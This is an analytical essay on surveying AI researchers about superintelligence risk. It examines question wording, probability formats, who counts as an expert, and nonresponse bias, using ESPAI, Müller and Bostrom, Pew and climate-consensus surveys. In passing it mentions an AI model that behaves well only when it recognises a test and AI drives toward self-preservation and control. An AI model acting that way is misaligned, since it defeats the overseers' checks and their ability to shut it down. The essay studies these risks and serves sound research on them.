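A respondent might also compare superintelligence with a future without it. If she thinks it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe but would prevent wars and pandemics that carry a 15% risk, she could call it the safer choice. Governments would need that comparison to decide whether superintelligence is worth building. But the consensus condition is about whether superintelligence will be safe, and a 10% risk of catastrophe is not safe just because the alternative is worse. A survey needs separate questions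 to measure both judgments.

### Dates, percentages and odds

The format of a question can change the answer, even when respondents agree on what they are estimating. For every milestone in ESPAI, half of the respondents named the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for each of several fixed years. In 2023, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second group's.

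Adamczewski found the same difference in the raw replies, so it does not come from the curves that the organisers fitted to them. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance in 20 years when asked to name a year, but a 30% chance in 20 years and 50% in 40 when asked to name a probability. For the automation of retail sales, the median respondent who was given fixed years put the chance at 50% by 2043. About 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

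Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Adamczewski also pools them, but he notes that a purist could call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable". That objection has merit. If researchers had a settled view of when HLMI will arrive, their predicted wait should not double when the question swaps the number it gives with the number it asks for. At least some of them seem to form a view only when asked, and the question's format then influences that view.

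The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied its persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave members of the same sample examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues report that the answers were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, which would reduce a 2% estimate to roughly one in tens of millions.

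The institute changed both the examples and the format in that follow-up, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. One thought that people who want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" write very different numbers in the two formats, because 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high. Another doubted this and proposed giving one group the examples as percentages and another group the same examples as odds, starting with a coin toss at 50% or 1 in 2. If the two groups gave similar answers, the examples would be the likelier cause of the drop.

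Grace doubts that the effect undermines ESPAI. She argues that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had presumably had more practice with small probabilities, yet their estimates were similar to the others' or slightly higher.

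These are good reasons to trust a median of 5%, but they are less helpful for a safety question, where the smallest answers matter most. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% entries stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and she rightly says that this doesn't affect the median. But if regulators set the limit at one in a million, an entry of 1% is ten thousand times too high and an entry of 0% passes. A respondent who believed the chance was one in ten million might write either. Averaging also hides differences between small answers. In Adamczewski's example, the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1%, a tenfold drop, lowers the average only to 5.05%.

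Round numbers also cause problems at less extreme limits. On the HLMI question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and 62% gave it less than 10%. Most of the 20% in between probably answered exactly 5%. If an organiser defines "safe" as a risk below 5%, 42% count as saying yes, but the share could be as high as 62% if the definition is "5% or less".

### Agree or disagree

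Survey organisers can avoid probabilities by asking people whether they agree with a statement. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) were asked whether they agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems "could" lead this century to a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, among 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323.

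The statement specifies the period and the severity of the outcome, but "plausible" and "could" leave the probability open. A researcher who puts the chance at 2% might agree because 2% is high for a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, or disagree because 2% is improbable. We therefore can't conclude that the 64% who disagreed thought AI was safe, or that the 36% who agreed thought a catastrophe was likely. The 36% is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. This would make sense if respondents took "plausible" to mean roughly a one in ten chance, but the two surveys covered different people and outcomes, so the match may be a coincidence.

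The "can be" in the example survey's proposition is open in the same way, and someone could consistently accept both that proposition and the Metasurvey's. Even if every respondent agreed that it "can be", they might all also consider a catastrophe plausible.

Two ESPAI questions suggest that such small words may matter a lot. In 2023, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of "typical" leading AI systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Among other respondents, the median answer was about even odds that "at least some" leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The extra fifteen years must explain part of the difference, but "at least some" is also a much easier standard to meet than "typical".

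Another known fault of agree/disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Organisers can measure this by giving half of the sample the opposite statement. If 90% agreed that superintelligence can be developed safely, and 30% of a similar group agreed that it cannot, then at least a fifth of the answers would depend on which statement people were given.

### When different wordings give the same answer

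Grace accepts that experts' forecasts change with the wording of the question, but she argues that their estimates of extreme risk are fairly consistent. In 2023 the four questions in the table had medians of 5%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and each respondent who finished the survey answered two of them. Some of the questions are narrower than "any AI disaster at any time", so a median of 5% on a narrow question implies at least 5% on the broad one. She concludes that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, however AI Impacts words the question.

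The argument is sound for that modest claim. A field that considered the risk negligible is unlikely to have produced those medians unless all four wordings share a fault that inflates the answers. All four did, however, ask for answers in percentages. The public's answers moved most when the institute both changed the format and supplied examples, and AI Impacts has not tried that combination on researchers.

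Similar answers are also weak evidence of reliability when the questions should have different answers. A respondent who wrote 5% after any question that mentioned extinction would look consistent. A better check is to make one change that should affect the estimate and, separately, one that should not. Reliable respondents would change their estimates only in the first case. ESPAI's forecasts of human-level AI fail the second test, because asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the date by 69 years. Its risk estimates barely changed in the first test, where adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points.

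Some ESPAI questions do pass. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on biases in AI models, and it made no detectable difference to their answers. A preference about what society should do now may be more stable than a guess about an event decades away. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance on the extinction question also looks fairly stable from year to year. It was 51% in 2024 and about 47% in 2023, averaged across the three extinction wordings and weighted by their number of answers.

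A claim that experts consider superintelligence safe needs more support than a claim that they take the risk seriously. If a third of experts gave a high risk in answer to just one reasonably worded question, that would put a consensus on safety in doubt. To establish that consensus, organisers would have to show agreement across every reasonable wording they could think of, including those that tend to produce the highest estimates.

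### A draft for the example survey

The organisers of the example survey could replace their proposition with the following.

> Suppose the ban on superintelligence ends in 2030 and, by 2040, a developer switches on the first AI system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.
>
> (a) What is the probability that this developer followed every step of the safety method in the attached document?
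>
> (b) Suppose the developer followed every step. What is the probability that, within 20 years of being switched on, the system causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future? Include disasters that result from people losing control of the system or using it to do harm.
>
> (c) Suppose instead that the developer skipped at least one step. What is the probability of the same outcome?
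>
> Give the total probability, not the difference from a world without superintelligence. Write each answer as a percentage and as "1 in X", or answer "I cannot judge" instead.

The opening supposition stops doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence from lowering the risk estimate, and makes it possible to tell the two experts at 5% apart. Its dates stop one respondent from assuming ten more years of safety research while another assumes eighty. The 20 years start when the developer switches the system on, so the system can't look safe just because it arrives late. The definition stops respondents from answering about HLMI or today's chatbots.

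Parts (a) to (c) separate whether superintelligence can be developed safely from whether it will be. A researcher might think there is a 70% chance that the developer follows the method, with a 1-in-1,000 risk if so and a 20% risk if not. She could honestly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely, yet her overall estimate of the risk would be 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. In the original survey she would have been one of the 2,160. The draft covers only the first system, so organisers who read the consensus condition as applying to every developer would have to ask about later systems too.

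Part (b) sets a single standard of severity, which excludes expensive software failures. It names both loss of control and deliberate harm, so respondents can't answer about only one of them. The instruction to give the total probability rules out answers that mean only "safer than the alternative" or "more good than bad".

Writing each answer both as a percentage and as "1 in N" lets a respondent notice that 1% means 1 in 100 when she had one in a million in mind. If the question gives examples of probabilities, they should range from common events, such as a coin landing heads, to rare ones, such as being struck by lightning, because a list of only rare events may lower the estimates. An "I cannot judge" option gives people an alternative to choosing 5% just because it sounds moderate. Before anyone answers, the organisers should publish the highest level of risk they will count as safe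 and say whether an answer exactly at that level passes.

AI Impacts tests its questions by having volunteers think aloud as they answer. This draft would need the same test, because "every step" or "loss of human control" may still mean different things to different people. Respondents would also have to do much more than judge a single proposition. They would have to read a technical description of a safety method and judge whether it would work on a system that nobody has built, and many of the 20,000 researchers on the invitation list may not have the background for that.

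## Deciding who counts as an expert

To answer the drafted question well, a respondent would need to know how companies behave under competition and how closely governments watch them, because whether a developer would follow every step of a safety method depends on both. To judge whether the method would work, the respondent would also need to understand machine learning and the ways very capable systems might fail. No profession covers all of this, so the organisers have to choose whose agreement to count. When two philosophers put the same question to four groups of AI experts, the groups' average estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 6% to 24%.

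### Five groups with a claim

AI Impacts invites authors from leading AI venues, and several other surveys start from similar lists. Organisers can't easily pack these lists with their allies, because reviewers with no stake in the survey chose the papers. The lists also include thousands of people who know how current systems work. But conferences accept papers for their contribution to machine learning, and an author may have spent a career on medical images without studying how a superintelligence might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy is not neutral, since he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, but his comparison holds whatever the true risk is.

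AI safety researchers have studied whether superintelligence can be safe, and if a company published a method for building it safely, they would probably be the first to find a flaw. The objection to relying on them is that many chose the field because they were already worried, so a survey of them partly reflects who enters the field.

Staff at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable systems, see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders see late or never. They are also well placed to judge whether their employer would follow a costly safety procedure. But many have a financial interest in the answer, and people who think the work too dangerous tend not to take the job. Laboratory staff are therefore also a selected group, probably skewed toward optimism, although the laboratories' safety teams may be an exception.

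Risk analysts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation know how safety arguments go wrong. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. An analyst would ask whether a single flaw, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, could defeat all three. If so, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The group's weakness is that its methods were developed for machines whose parts have known failure rates and which do not try to outwit their operators.

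Experienced forecasters have records of accuracy on political and economic questions, and most have no career in AI to protect. They may be the best judges of what companies and governments will do. But few of them could assess a technical safety method, and their records come from questions that were settled within a few years. Preferring them to AI experts would also change the result a great deal. In the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the median AI expert's.

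### The same question to four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013, a decade before ESPAI's third round. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines could someday do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being existential catastrophe.

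| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
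| All four | about 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The combined 18% depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 42% of the answers. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the average would fall to about 12%. The average for the most-cited authors alone was 8%.

Müller and Bostrom describe the difference as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work, so the labels don't fit well. A more likely explanation is that people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence expect more from the technology. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, while the median for the most-cited authors was 50%. Someone who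 expects far more powerful machines can reasonably expect more danger from them. The AGI group also gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome, at 28% compared with 20% for the most-cited authors.

Some experts reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and a longtime critic of AI's claims, refused to fill in what he called a biased questionnaire, because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the rest agreed with Dreyfus. Leaving experts who believe superintelligence is impossible out of a survey about whether it would be safe is defensible, but the organisers should say how many there were, because readers might otherwise take the remaining experts for the whole field.

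### What AI researchers know about the risk

Field surveyed AI researchers about their familiarity with the study of AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 answers. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including the alignment problem (the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests), scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), and instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on).

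A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, but only 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

Not knowing a term is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. About two-fifths of the respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised idea from machine learning itself, but that wouldn't disqualify them as AI experts. A researcher can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

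Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned on average. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But most of the links between familiarity and opinion were modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

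The gap between professions was much larger. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field's averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. These few people knew the terms and doubted the reassurances, so they could account for much of the correlation in the whole sample.

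Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature more than from disagreement with it. His experiment gives this little support. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk, and then repeated his questions. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people had read. If lack of exposure were the main reason for doubt, the passages on risk should have had more effect. But each text took under five minutes to read, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a year of study, and only 87 respondents continued past the reading.

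### A broader definition of "expert"

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, used a wider definition and found a more hopeful group. They listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including NeurIPS, meetings on AI ethics and trade events on AI in finance and health care. Their experts included people who apply AI or study its social effects as well as people who build it. From the list they identified 8,377 people in the United States, found email addresses for 7,933 and received 1,013 answers, a response rate of 12%. Forty per cent of the experts were students, and 66% worked at a college or university.

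Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 20% of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 35% of the public. Experts may be less worried because they understand the technology better. They may also like it more because they have benefited from it, since 76% expected to benefit personally from its wider use, compared with 24% of the public.

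The average also depended on who was in the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect, and men outnumbered women by more than three to one. With equal numbers of each, the share would have been about 50%. Answers also differed by employer on a question that bears directly on whether a developer would follow a safety method. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

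Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it to match the population, but nobody knows the make-up of the world's, or even America's, AI experts. Pew Research Center's results represent only the people who replied, and Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, says in Pew's *Q&A* that they do not represent all AI experts. The example survey would have the same limit, even with its 20,000 names.

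### Agreement and expertise in climate science

Climate researchers have dealt with a similar problem by reporting agreement at several levels of expertise. The geologist Peter Doran and a colleague invited 10,257 Earth scientists to a survey published in 2009 and received 3,146 answers. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the survey ten years later, which drew 2,780 responses from 10,929 invitations. The researchers also counted the climate papers of respondents who called themselves climate experts, so that nobody could join the expert group just by claiming to belong.

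| Respondents | 2009 survey: human activity is a significant factor in changing temperatures | 2019 survey: warming is mostly due to human activity |
|---|---|---|
| All who answered | 82% | 91% |
| Economic geologists, who study minerals and fuels | 47% | 84% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
| Climate specialists | 97% (75 of 77) | 98.7% of 153 |
| Specialists with 20 or more climate papers in five years | – | 100% |

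Agreement rises with expertise in both surveys. It was also lower among the American public than among specialists: 58% of the public gave the same answer in a 2008 Gallup poll as 97% of the specialists. The 2009 survey would have reported less agreement if it had included more economic geologists, even if every climate scientist had given the same answer.

The outsiders also moved towards the specialists. *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, a Louisiana State University news article, reports that agreement among economic geologists rose from 47% to 84%. It rose even though the second survey asked about a stronger claim, using "mostly" instead of "a significant factor". The exact size of the shift is uncertain, because different people answered each time and the 2009 survey included only 103 economic geologists. But a shift on this scale suggests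 that the specialists had evidence that could persuade people outside their field.

### If expertise brings more worry

AI safety shows no such steady trend. The experts McClain and colleagues surveyed were less concerned about major harm than the public, but safety specialists seem to be much more concerned. The safety leaders' median of 25% was well above the ESPAI researchers' 10%, though the two questions differed. Yet the ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines were at most slightly more worried than the rest. The increase in worry therefore appears mainly among people who work on safety professionally, where self-selection should be strongest.

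Selection could produce a large gap in worry between safety experts and other researchers, even if studying safety changed nobody's mind. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 are worried about superintelligence. A fifth of the worried researchers go into safety (200 people), and so do 0.5% of the 9,000 others (45 people). Safety then has 245 researchers, 82% of whom are worried, compared with 8% of the 9,755 outside it. A survey would show that safety experts were about ten times as likely to be worried.

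Choosing experts by their publication counts is less likely to exclude sceptics in climate science than in AI safety. A scientist who doubted that humans were warming the planet could still build a career studying clouds or ocean currents and be surveyed as a climate specialist. An AI researcher who considers the risk of superintelligence absurd has little reason to write 20 papers about it, so counting safety papers would exclude many knowledgeable sceptics. Climate scientists can also check their theories against temperature records, whereas safety researchers can test theirs only on systems weaker than a superintelligence.

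None of this shows that the safety researchers are wrong, since people often enter a field because they have noticed something others have missed. To separate the effect of studying safety from this self-selection, organisers could ask safety researchers what risk they would have given before they joined the field. But people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A randomised trial would be better. The organisers could recruit 400 AI researchers who have never worked on safety, pay a random half to spend a month examining a safety method and the criticisms of it, and then survey all 400. If the half that studied the method were more worried than the other half, self-selection could not explain the difference.

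Whichever explanation is right, greater worry among safety specialists would matter more for the consensus condition than for an estimate of the risk. A reader who thinks the specialists are biased might reasonably discount their 25% estimate, but it would be much harder to claim a scientific consensus on safety while most people who study safety disagreed. If these specialists came to agree that superintelligence is safe, that would be unusually strong evidence, because they would have given up a belief that drew many of them to the work.

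### Naming the groups in advance

Suppose that 180 of the 300 safety researchers in the example survey (60%) agree, rather than 90 as in the earlier breakdown, and that the headline figure is still 90%. The other 1,980 people who agreed must then come from the remaining 2,100 respondents, which is 94% of them. The safety researchers make up an eighth of the sample but half of the 240 people who said no.

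A small group has little influence on a combined percentage. If all 300 safety researchers had disagreed and everyone else had answered as before, the overall result would still have been 82.5%. If the sample had contained equal numbers of safety researchers and others, and the split of opinion within each group had stayed the same, the result would have been 77%. The 13-point difference between 77% and 90% comes from whom the organisers chose to invite.

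Reporting the groups separately solves only part of the problem, because an organiser who has seen the answers can still redraw the boundaries. If a rule required each group to reach 80% agreement, the safety researchers would fail at 60%. But the organiser could broaden "safety" to include 600 respondents who work on fairness and software reliability and who agree at the same 94% rate as everyone else outside the group. The enlarged group of 900 would pass with 83%. A critic of superintelligence could do the reverse by narrowing the group to people who work on loss of control.

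The organisers should therefore publish the groups, and the test for belonging to each, before they send any invitations. For safety researchers, the test could be a minimum number of relevant papers in the past five years, which the organisers would check against publication records, as Myers and colleagues did. Myers and colleagues also treated expertise as a scale, and the example survey could do the same by reporting agreement separately for people with no safety papers, a few, and many. Laboratory staff often don't publish, so employment would be a better test for them. Some people will belong to two groups. It is sensible to count their answers in each group's results, as Müller and Bostrom did, but any overall total should count each person once.

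Each group also needs enough respondents. With 300 randomly chosen respondents, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance would not explain the gap between 60% and 94%. With seven respondents, the margin would be about 36 points. A general invitation list may reach very few safety researchers, risk analysts or laboratory staff, so the organisers would have to recruit each of these groups from a separate list.

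If a survey requires agreement in every group, critics may object that safety researchers get a veto, and that people who have built careers on a danger may never declare it over. This objection has some merit and is a reason to set the threshold below unanimity. But many safety researchers are trying to invent a method that works, and they would have strong reasons to announce that they had succeeded. If 94% of other researchers accepted a method and 60% of safety researchers did, the organisers should report both figures and the safety researchers' objections, rather than average the figures and call the result a consensus.

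## Low response rates and who stays silent

Of the 20,000 researchers invited to the example survey, 17,600 didn't answer. The 90% agreement among the 2,400 who did is a fair estimate for the whole list if the two groups hold similar views. The survey has nonresponse bias if their views on the question differ.

ESPAI has the same problem, and its response rate has fallen in every round.

| Round | Who received invitations | Answers | Response rate |
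|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of one year's authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors from six venues, 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors from six venues, 19,874 addresses | 2,052 | about 10% |

The 2024 response rate comes from press reports. SMARTmania says that about a tenth of those contacted replied, and Portfolio's counts of invitations and answers work out to 10.3%.

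Response rates also depend on what the organisers count. In 2023 AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names, found addresses for 20,066 of them and had 1,607 emails bounce. The 2,778 respondents were 15% of the people it could reach but 13% of the people it had set out to survey. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 95% of respondents finished the questionnaire. In 2022 only 73% finished, so the rate for complete answers that year was about 12%.

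These rates are ordinary for the field, though a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large bias. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers got 20%, and the NLP Community Metasurvey got 5%.

### What AI Impacts did about it

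AI Impacts tried to raise its response rate among people of all opinions. In 2023 it ran a pilot that offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people would not accept or decline because of their views on extinction.

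To see how those who answered differed from those who did not, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

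Most of these traits had little connection with people's forecasts, so their effect on the results should be small. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Suppose women were 10% of the field but 7% of respondents, and their answers to some question differed from men's by 20 percentage points. The error would be 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their low turnout would have made the field look slightly less worried than it was.

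AI Impacts could not compare the opinions of respondents and nonrespondents. Two professors of the same age, with the same job and citation record, might disagree completely about superintelligence, and only one of them might be willing to take a 16-minute survey about it. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve of the almost 20,000 invitees used it. Two of them said they declined partly because they did not want the survey to help campaigns for slower AI progress, or to draw attention from present problems to long-term risks. Such refusals would inflate ESPAI's risk estimates, but twelve replies are too few to show how common they are.

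### When silence biases a result

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), a meta-analysis by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, found that a survey's response rate by itself was a poor guide to the size of its nonresponse bias. The meta-analysis covered 59 studies that had some way of estimating the bias, such as official records that included nonrespondents. Bias also varied a great deal between questions within the same survey, even though they shared one response rate.

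When a survey reports the percentage of experts who agree with a proposition, the bias from nonresponse equals the share of invitees who don't answer, multiplied by the difference in agreement between those who answer and those who don't. A survey with a 5% response rate is unbiased, apart from chance, if that difference is zero, but a large difference biases the result even when the response rate is respectable.

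Without assumptions about the 17,600 people who didn't respond, the example survey shows only that between 10.8% and 98.8% of the 20,000 invitees agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. The lower figure assumes that all the nonrespondents disagree, which leaves only the 2,160 respondents who agreed. The higher figure assumes that the nonrespondents all agree, which gives (2,160 + 17,600) ÷ 20,000. Neither extreme is believable, but the responses alone can't rule out either.

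To narrow that range, the organisers need an assumption about how opinion affects response rates. If those who agree were three times as likely to answer as those who disagree, the nine-to-one ratio among respondents would have to be divided by three, so invitees would agree by three to one, or 75%. Of the 15,000 invitees who agree, 14.4% would answer, giving 2,160 responses. Of the 5,000 who disagree, 4.8% would answer, giving 240. These are exactly the results the organisers have now.

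| How likely agreers are to answer, relative to disagreers | Agreement among all 20,000 |
|---|---|
| One-third as likely | 96% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 1.5 times | 86% |
| Twice | 82% |
| Three times | 75% |
| Nine times | 50% |

If the organisers had set the consensus threshold at 80%, the true level of agreement would fall below it once experts who agreed were more than 2.25 times as likely to answer as those who disagreed.

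The table omits the response rate because it would not change the figures. If 72% of agreers and 24% of disagreers had answered, the overall response rate would have been 60%, and 75% agreement among invitees would still have appeared as 90% among respondents. But a higher response rate limits how wrong the result can be. With a 60% response rate and 90% agreement among respondents, agreement among all invitees must be between 54% and 94%.

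### Finding dissent and ruling it out

A survey with modest turnout can establish that dissenters exist. In ESPAI 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is about 1,030 people. Even if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, those 1,030 would still be almost 6% of the 18,459 people with working addresses. This minimum assumes that respondents meant what they entered and that the addresses belonged to the researchers AI Impacts intended to survey.

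A claim that a fifth of the field sees such a risk requires the mild assumption that about 17% of the researchers who did not respond share this view, which is less than half the rate among respondents.

Showing that few researchers dissent is much harder. To prove that at least 80% of the 20,000 people in the example survey agree, without assuming anything about nonrespondents, the organisers need 16,000 of them to say yes. That requires an 80% response rate even if every respondent agrees. If 90% of respondents agree, they need 17,778 responses, a rate of 89%. No round of ESPAI has come close to either rate.

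With a 12% response rate, the organisers have to argue that the researchers who did not respond are not very different from those who did. The consensus condition requires the claim that hardly any researcher objects, which depends on the views of people who did not respond. Nonresponse is less of a problem for the claim that many AI researchers are worried, because a thousand respondents said they were.

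### The argument over ESPAI's sample

A public dispute about nonresponse began in January 2024, when Grace (2024) summarised the third round for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter who posts as lilly replied that a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about AI researchers in general. The commenter argued that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did. According to lilly, leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and other surveys get higher rates without paying respondents $50 each.

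Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated how large the bias could plausibly be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 20%. He thought a threefold effect implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of at most about 1.5, and he proposed a similar figure for opinions, which would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

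That is a better way to argue about nonresponse than comparing response rates, because a critic can dispute the size of the effect and see how the conclusion changes. Christiano's figure is still a guess. He had found no research to help estimate it, and differences in turnout between juniors and seniors do not show how strongly opinions affect turnout. He also pointed out that payment has mixed effects. People who answer for the money are less likely to be motivated by their views, but $50 attracts students more than it attracts senior staff at AI companies.

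Grace's defence, set out in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025, relies mostly on how people behaved after opening the survey. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it, and 492 of them (15%) left without answering anything. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace argues that if researchers who find talk of extinction ridiculous were avoiding the survey in large numbers, more of them should have quit when they reached the extinction questions.

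She also checked whether the result came from enthusiasts. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So a few committed safety researchers who were eager to take part can't have produced the 5% figure.

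A milder and more widespread tendency for worried researchers to respond could still explain the 5% median. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it less. If the first group were only 1.4 times as likely to answer (58 ÷ 42), the two groups would be equal in size among all invitees, and any larger difference would put the median for all invitees below 5%. Christiano considers a difference of this size plausible. The median might then be 3% or 4%, which is not much more reassuring, but the 5% figure is less secure than Grace's checks suggest.

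The same caution applies to changes between rounds. Christiano suggests that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons over time, which is true if the same kinds of people stay silent each year. But turnout fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024. The share of respondents giving at least 10% on the general extinction question rose from 47% to 51%. If worried researchers had become about 17% more likely to answer, relative to others, that alone would produce the rise without any change of opinion.

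Some recipients may also have recognised who was running the survey, which could have affected whether they responded. AI Impacts' emails named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different institutional logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each version had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

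Grace and Christiano have the better case on the main point. Even with a threefold effect, nearly a fifth of AI researchers would still have given at least a 10% chance to an outcome like extinction, and nobody has proposed a mechanism by which an invitation about "AI progress" would produce a much larger effect. Lilly is right that readers should put little trust in the exact percentages.

The organisers of the example survey could not use this defence. If their result might end a ban on superintelligence, the press would report the survey before the invitations went out, and every researcher would know what it was about and what was at stake, even if the subject line was vague. Researchers' opinions would then affect whether they responded far more directly than in ESPAI, and a threefold effect would look less implausible.

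### An audience that chose to come

A Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 gives some idea of how strong self-selection can be when everyone knows the topic. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer. They surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 129 of about 180 people answered the first questionnaire, a 72% response rate that would be acceptable in a medical journal.

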